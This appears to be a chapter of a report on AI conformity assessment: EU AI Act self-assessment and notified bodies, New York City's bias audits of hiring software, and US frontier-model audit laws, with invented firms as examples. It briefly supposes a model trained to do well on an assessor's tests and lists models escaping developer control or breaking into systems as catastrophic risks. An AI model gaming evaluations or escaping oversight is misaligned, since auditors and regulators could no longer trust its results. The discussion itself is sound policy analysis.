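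Sortwell's software falls under employment, so no notified body will examine it. The same goes for software that scores loan applicants, marks exams or helps officials assess asylum claims. The Act prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas. The Commission can transfer any of the seven to notified bodies, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether the bodies have enough capacity.

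A provider may also decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that decision and register the system. Sortwell can't use this exception because its software profiles people, but other companies first assess for themselves whether the high-risk rules apply to them.

### How a provider assesses itself

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* reproduces the Act's procedure for internal control. Under this procedure, Sortwell first verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its software) meets the Act's requirements. It then checks its technical documentation against the rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, it verifies that it designed the software, and will monitor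 it in use, as the documentation describes.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns these requirements into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider used high-quality data for training and testing. A careless manager could answer them as quickly as the forty questions on Sortwell's first checklist. The Act differs from a checklist mainly because the company must have evidence for its answers and can face legal consequences if they are false.

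Sortwell has to compile a technical file on the software's design, data and test results, and keep it for ten years. Someone with authority signs a declaration of conformity, by which the company takes legal responsibility, and Sortwell puts the CE mark on its product. Both the declaration and the mark are the company's own statements. Sortwell also registers the system in an EU database.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so Sortwell could still argue that a 4% error rate is good enough. However, providers must declare their accuracy in the instructions for use, so the hospital group would see an error rate of 4% in one supplier's instructions and 0.4% in the other's, if both measured the same thing.

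After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand the technical file and the test data, and in some circumstances the source code. It can order Sortwell to correct the software or withdraw it. This enforcement power is unusual. Schwab and colleagues studied AI evaluation bodies set up by governments in twenty jurisdictions and found that almost none had the power to act on their findings.

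A provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the maximum is the higher of the two figures, and for small ones the lower. If Sortwell has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum is

3% × €20 million = €600,000.

Misleading an authority carries a separate fine.

The threat is only as good as the chance of discovery. If an authority examines one file in fifty, a dishonest provider with Sortwell's turnover can expect to lose at most

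2% × €600,000 = €12,000,

which may be less than the cost of proper tests. National governments have also been slow to appoint the authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. An overview by the Future of Life Institute was still tracking designations and national plans in June 2026.

### When a change requires a new assessment

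A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This applies even if the system stays with its current user.

Under the Act, a system that continues to learn needs no new assessment for updates that follow a plan in its technical file. Suppose Sortwell plans in that file to have its software learn from new applications each month, and to reject any update that takes a group's shortlisting ratio below 0.90. A new way of reading foreign nursing diplomas would probably need a new assessment because it is outside that plan.

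Sortwell is the first to judge which kind of change it has made, and its engineers have already called one such change a bug fix. Guidelines could make it harder for the company to choose the answer that suits it. Guidelines on substantial modification are on a list of planned guidelines on IPEX, the document exchange for the EU's parliaments.

### What a notified body examines

A company that sells face-recognition software for identifying people at a distance must follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* if no harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Under this procedure, a notified body examines the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation.

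The notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the company's tests are unsatisfactory. It can access the trained model if other reasonable ways of checking have failed. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, during which the body carries out periodic audits and must approve changes that could affect compliance.

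Jacobs and colleagues consider it essential to assess both an AI product and the organisation behind it. A single inspection cannot show how a system will behave after it learns from new data, so the assessor also needs to know how the company will notice and deal with a decline in performance. Under internal control, nobody from outside checks whether the quality system still works.

The company can choose its notified body and pays the fee, which creates the incentives that damaged Gujarat's pollution audits. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the Act avoids these incentives by assigning the assessment to a market surveillance authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds another exception. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a biometric system based on it, the Commission's AI Office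 is in most cases responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The company can no longer choose its assessor, but it still pays the notified body directly.

Conformity assessment is more complicated for AI in products such as lifts, because older product laws offer many different procedures. In some, an assessor examines a specimen of the product but not the maker's quality system, while others cover only the quality system. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the original Act for accepting procedures for AI that leave out the quality system, and warned that the Commission's draft of the Omnibus would create the opposite gap. The final text addresses both objections by requiring assessment of the quality system, later surveillance and examination of the AI system's technical documentation.

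Most custom-made medical devices do not need third-party assessment under medical device law, even when a failure could kill someone. Because the AI Act uses that assessment to decide which product components are high-risk, an AI safety component in such a device can be exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus did not add a rule to cover these devices. It also confirmed that makers of some other products may avoid using a notified body if they apply harmonised standards that cover both the product's own requirements and those for AI.

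### Dates, standards and assessors in December 2026

No provider yet has to complete any of these assessments under the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the European Union published the Omnibus, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It did so mainly because standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Guides from before July 2026, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, still give the old dates.

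The rules also exempt systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. If Sortwell starts selling version 5 in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private hospitals without an assessment until it makes such a change. A company that updates its software every few weeks will not benefit for long, unless it stops improving the product to keep the exemption. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

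EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements for providers' quality management systems, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Earlier drafts were numbered prEN 18286. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the standard as applicable to any sector and meant mainly for organisations that sell high-risk systems or put them into service.

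EN 18286 does not by itself exempt the face-recognition company from using a notified body. The choice of internal control depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and the duty to have a quality management system is in a different section of the Act. A further standard, prEN 18285, which the German engineering association VDE describes as forthcoming, would give notified bodies a common framework with the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements.

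Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that would approve notified bodies to assess AI-enabled medical devices. Under the Omnibus, bodies that already assess products can examine the AI in them if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 and can use a single application where the product law provides for one.

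Each notified body will be designated only for particular products and technologies. Separate codes cover, for example, systems that process images, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. This should prevent a body with expertise in lifts from certifying a kind of AI it has never tested.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, found ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient to show that a quality management system meets the Act, so Sortwell's existing certificate may not be enough. The standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights from particular products.

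The standards differ most clearly in what they mean by good management. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, a draft of the European standard, uses "quality" to mean compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Sortwell's managers could set a 5% limit on missed applicants because they found the risk acceptable. Under the Act, they would also have to show that the remaining risk to the applicants was acceptable.

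Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) makes a similar criticism of AI management standards in general. Its expert group found that the standards regulate how organisations make decisions but "lack clear direction on what to solve for", whether safety, efficiency or profit. The group wanted governments to set the goals because standards committees lack the legitimacy to do so. That argument seems right, but legislation can still leave much undecided. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, which a standards committee or each provider still has to turn into a number.

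Sortwell could use its existing release records, impact assessments and internal audits in the new quality system. It would have to add whatever else the Act requires, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give it a presumption of conformity.

### The PIP breast implants

A notified body can follow the rules and still miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark after TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

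TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The delivery notes could have revealed that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in a German patient's case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. So the weakness was partly in the procedure itself. The EU's medical device law of the same year requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

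A software company could make a similar swap much more easily, by submitting one model for assessment and selling another that is cheaper to run. There would be no raw material purchases to reveal the switch. The assessor can guard against this by calculating a hash of the model it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could later visit a customer without warning and check that the customer's model has the same hash. This would catch a secret substitution but not a company that had trained its model to do well on the assessor's tests.

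The PIP case is also relevant to internal control, because PIP deceived an outside body even though that body had visited its factory. For AI systems used in hiring, lending and asylum, the Act relies on the provider's own examination, and the first outsider to read the technical file may be an official investigating a complaint.

### AIUC-1, IEEE CertifAIEd and Dubai's rules

Some voluntary schemes test AI products more often than the Act requires. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from AI Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for such agents. Independent auditors examine a company's safeguards, and every quarter testers try to make the agent fail, for instance by leaking data. If Sortwell released forty versions of an agent in a year, about ten would come out between rounds of tests, compared with forty under an annual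 scheme.

In 2026 the company and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. The pairing is sensible because the accountant checks whether the audited business follows its procedures, while the testers check what its agent does. Desai calls it a promising step towards more rigorous assessment, but that is a vendor's opinion, and the offering is too new to show whether certified agents fail less often.

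Insurers have a reason to want accurate tests, but an insurer that writes its own standard also earns more if many companies pass, so a buyer should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

IEEE CertifAIEd, from the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, focuses on ethics. An authorised assessor examines a particular product or service against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and successful applicants may display IEEE's mark. The criteria are more specific than a general promise of ethical AI, but much of the evidence concerns how the developer handles these issues. The hospital group would still want to see shortlisting ratios and check which version the assessor examined and when.

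Dubai's scheme has legal force, but only within the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data protection law. The district's 2023 Regulation 10 covers autonomous systems that process personal data. A company may use such a system for high-risk processing only if the data protection commissioner has set audit and certification requirements and the system meets them. The company must also appoint an officer to oversee the system. A public official therefore controls the requirements, rather than the developer or a certifier competing for clients. The EU's rules for hiring software have no equivalent step before sale.

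### The cost to small developers

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's value.

These figures leave out the largest expense for many start-ups. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on setting one up and about €71,400 a year on maintaining it. At the lower figure, the cost over five years is

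€193,000 + (5 × €71,400) = €550,000.

To recover the same cost, a developer with 20 customers would need €27,500 from each, while a competitor with 2,000 customers would need only €275 from each. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, used such figures in 2021 to argue that one high-risk system could cost a small business up to €400,000. Some small developers would then abandon hiring or medical software, leaving buyers with a few large suppliers. Desai warns more generally that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

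Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the think tank had treated an upper estimate as typical. Many companies already have a quality management system and need only extend it, and one system can serve several products. All of these figures were forecast before the standards existed, so they are a weak basis for a 2027 budget.

The European Union has since reduced some of the burden. Small companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Independent small companies can also meet parts of the quality-system rules in a simplified way. One of the better arguments for internal control is that Sortwell avoids paying a notified body's fee.

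Shorter forms reduce paperwork but can't make a proper test much cheaper. Sortwell would still need its roughly 3,000 clean tests, however few people it employs. A small company's mistake harms a rejected nurse as much as a large company's. Governments could reduce the cost without accepting weaker evidence by paying for test data that every developer of hiring software could use, such as a large set of realistic applications with foreign diplomas.

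## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires an independent audit of hiring software every year, whereas the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own. The City Council passed the requirement as Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms.

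### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, the job must be at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The audit requirement applies to early screening as well as the final decision. An employer that uses software to search a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply needs no audit, because those people have not applied yet.

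The tool must also "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) lists the three ways it can do so: the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two New York hospitals use the same version of Sortwell's software. One needs an audit because it gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and a written test and work experience 30% each. The other doesn't need one because it gives the score 30% and the test 40%.

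The department does not approve or list auditors. Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the software's vendor, if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they have a financial interest in either company. Sortwell may commission an audit and pass the report to its customers, but each customer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit is done. As in most audits, the client chooses and pays the auditor.

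The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the number whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The law's central figure, the impact ratio, is the comparison that Sortwell's auditors made: a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women:

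80 ÷ 200 = 40%
45 ÷ 150 = 30%
30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

American regulators have traditionally compared this ratio with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer below that threshold may be able to show that its selection method is relevant to the job, and one above it can still lose a discrimination case.

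The tool in the example is three women short of the 48 out of 150 that would have given a ratio of exactly 0.8. With so few applicants, chance could account for much of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 1.01. The city sets no specific requirement for statistical significance.

Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule and sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but the department does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

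Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If a tool produces scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would usually score close to 1.0 in a large sample but would be useless for finding good nurses. The law also does not require ratios for age or disability, so a New York report could omit Sortwell's ratio of 0.70 for older applicants, the worst result in its earlier audit.

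The median can be a poor substitute for the cut-off that recruiters use. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If recruiters read only the top 20 applications, and 15 of those are from men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33.

Combining data can hide differences too. Auditors may pool records from several employers, even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for nursing posts, then 30 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants for cleaning posts. Across both jobs, it selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group, for a ratio of 1.0, although the ratio for nursing is 0.6. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports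 on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles, and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

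| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study cannot show how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law because they don't know whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

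The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and the law offers it no protection for publishing. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The department's penalties start at $375, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). Some employers may reasonably decide that not publishing is cheaper, which would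 make the published ratios look better than those from all audits.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less reassuring results in a larger collection. For *Auditing the Audits*, they gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, whose reports contained an average of about 30 ratios each, because a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits.

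Missing data made even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose the example above had 40 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 of 190, and the ratio would fall to 0.59. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed the number of missing records and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that such an extreme case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

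Auditors can also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule is meant to avoid unreliable figures for tiny groups, but a percentage cutoff can also exclude groups large enough to measure. In a pooled dataset of 100,000 applicants, for example, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of ratios under this rule, most of them for Indigenous groups.

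The law allows test data when real records are too scarce, and 16% of the reports used it. Some of those auditors had created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so these tests couldn't show whether the software was biased. Employers using a tool for the first time can also rely on pooled data that includes none of their own records.

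### What the auditors experienced

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. One compared it to the first pancake of a batch, which is "always pretty awful".

The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law applies to employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The rules forbid guessing applicants' sex or race, but auditors reported that people still did it. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

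The auditors also disagreed about their own role. Some did the audit and also offered advice on reducing bias, while others thought an independent auditor should give no advice. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, so they were in effect self-assessments. One interviewee pointed out that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

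The law had some useful effects. One auditor found that it prompted clients to write down how their AI systems worked and discuss them with staff. Some employers stopped using the tools in New York, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That removes the risk of a biased algorithm, but the recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

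### The Comptroller's review and changes in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of these may not be violations, since an employer may turn out to be exempt. But the definition alone can't explain the difference, because both teams worked under the same law.

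The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

In 2026 there are signs of tougher enforcement, but not yet of a change in the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money and staff, but these changes concern its work in general, and hiring software may not be a priority. In October the City Council held a hearing on several AI bills, at which the privacy group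 EPIC testified, but the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still describes the original audit and notice requirements.

Federal policy has moved in the other direction. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a federal memo in June which argued that enforcement against disparate impact, the kind of unequal outcome that an impact ratio measures, contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. Employers that publish a low ratio may now have less to fear from federal regulators, but they still have to consider private lawsuits and the city's own discrimination law.

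### Which faults belong to this law

Local Law 144's definition is too narrow. Vendors and large employers lobbied for narrower wording, and Groves and colleagues attribute much of the law's failure to the late addition of the "substantially assist" test. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Both hospitals in the earlier example would then need an audit.

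Some employer discretion is unavoidable, because under most laws a company first decides for itself whether the rules apply. But a New York employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone. If the city kept a register of audits and required employers to record their claims of exemption there, as the EU AI Act requires of providers, inspectors could check those claims.

Any audit law would face poor access to data, because vendors have secrets to protect and applicants can decline to state their race. New York made the problem worse by placing no duty on vendors, partly because a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. A state or national government could require them to cooperate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

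Any single metric will miss some kinds of unfairness, but New York itself chose to use the median and to set no pass mark. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would at least force employers to act on the worst results, but it would also give them and their auditors a stronger reason to select favourable data. It would work better with rules on sampling and with repeat checks by a second auditor.

The clearest weakness in the city's enforcement of the law is its reliance on complaints. A rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked her has no reason to complain. The department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants most need an inspector in these cases, because an inspector can ask the employer what software it uses and check the answer.

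## American rules for outside audits of frontier AI developers

New York City's law covers employers but not the companies that build the general-purpose models behind much of their software. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual outside audits of those companies, starting in 2028. California has passed two laws about auditors, Virginia has ordered a study, and six companies have voluntarily promised the White House to hire auditors.

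### Which developers Illinois will audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large AI developers, but neither state required an annual audit.

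The text of the law, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later training counts towards the total. Suppose Larkfield, the invented frontier developer, uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it:

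8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Larkfield's model is over the threshold. A start-up with an identical model and $200 million in revenue would have to publish some basic facts about it but would not need an audit, although its model could do just as much harm.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. This definition excludes unfair hiring.

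The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds the company chooses for when a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards it will apply, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from models that only its own staff use.

### How the Illinois audit works

Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these duties. The audit also covers the developer's reports on new models, its regular summaries to the state emergency agency about risks from internal use, and the accuracy of its public statements about catastrophic risk.

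The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Larkfield therefore can't offer a bonus for a favourable report, but it can hire a different firm next year if it dislikes this year's report. The act does not create a body to approve auditors or inspect their work, although several researchers have proposed one.

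Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company may make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding months later. The act doesn't specify an AI Assurance Level or mention access to the models, so an auditor who wants to test Larkfield's model would have to argue that the test is reasonably necessary.

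The signed report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough power to carry it out. The report also lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods, and the kinds of information they reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Officials who request the report can also receive a redacted version, so they may see no more of the evidence than the public does.

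The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires an auditor in January 2028 might not have a report to publish until much later that year.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is a violation, and so is breaking the company's own framework. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is

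$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

of annual revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% for breaches of the rules on high-risk systems. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. The bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent.

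Illinois avoids one weakness of New York City's Local Law 144, which lets employers decide privately that they are exempt. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The emergency agency will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone can see whether a well-known developer is missing and ask why.

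### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. The laws regulate evaluators and auditors, but neither requires developers to have their models audited.

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether Larkfield follows California's existing law on frontier AI would have to register, but a research group that only measures how well Larkfield's model writes attack code probably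 would not.

To register, auditors must supply their qualifications, the California laws they audit against, the standards they apply, and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They do not have to pass an exam, and the state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers can therefore take registration as evidence that an auditor has accepted certain rules, but not as proof of skill.

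Some of those rules are stricter than anything in the Illinois act. Auditors may not examine a system or control that they materially designed or operated for the client, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client. The final law bans job negotiations only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could apply to Larkfield the day after signing its report.

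The auditor must give the client a signed report with the results, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and the audit's limitations, including gaps in access. The client doesn't have to publish it. Auditors keep their evidence for ten years, which would help an investigator examine an old audit after an accident. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

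Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

### Voluntary verification under SB 813

SB 813 creates a higher status, called independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that the agency designates as having demonstrated expertise in judging an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write the application requirements and designation criteria by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

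Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, provided the fee does not depend on the outcome. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance because of a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to publish its assessments of particular models.

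California does not require anyone to hire an IVO to develop or operate AI, so the scheme depends on companies wanting the assessment. To encourage them, the first version on AI would have made certification a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide it.

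Reducing the reward was sensible. If Larkfield's certified model helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, the first draft could have left the hospital without a remedy even if the certifier had missed an obvious fault. But the smaller reward gives developers less reason to volunteer, especially those that expect a bad result.

### Virginia's study

Virginia has not yet decided whether to have AI verification organisations. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study a framework for organisations that would assess AI against standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. The governor approved the bill on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), and the law took effect on 1 July.

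The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, which standards already exist, what other states do, and the cost. It must examine whether licensing is feasible only if it recommends a framework. *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) sets a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report to legislators. The act places no duties on developers or auditors and has no penalties.

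### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safety controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

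1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

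Similar layers are common in banking and other regulated industries. If Larkfield's engineers ignore an auditor's warning, the auditor can take it to directors with the power to overrule them. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

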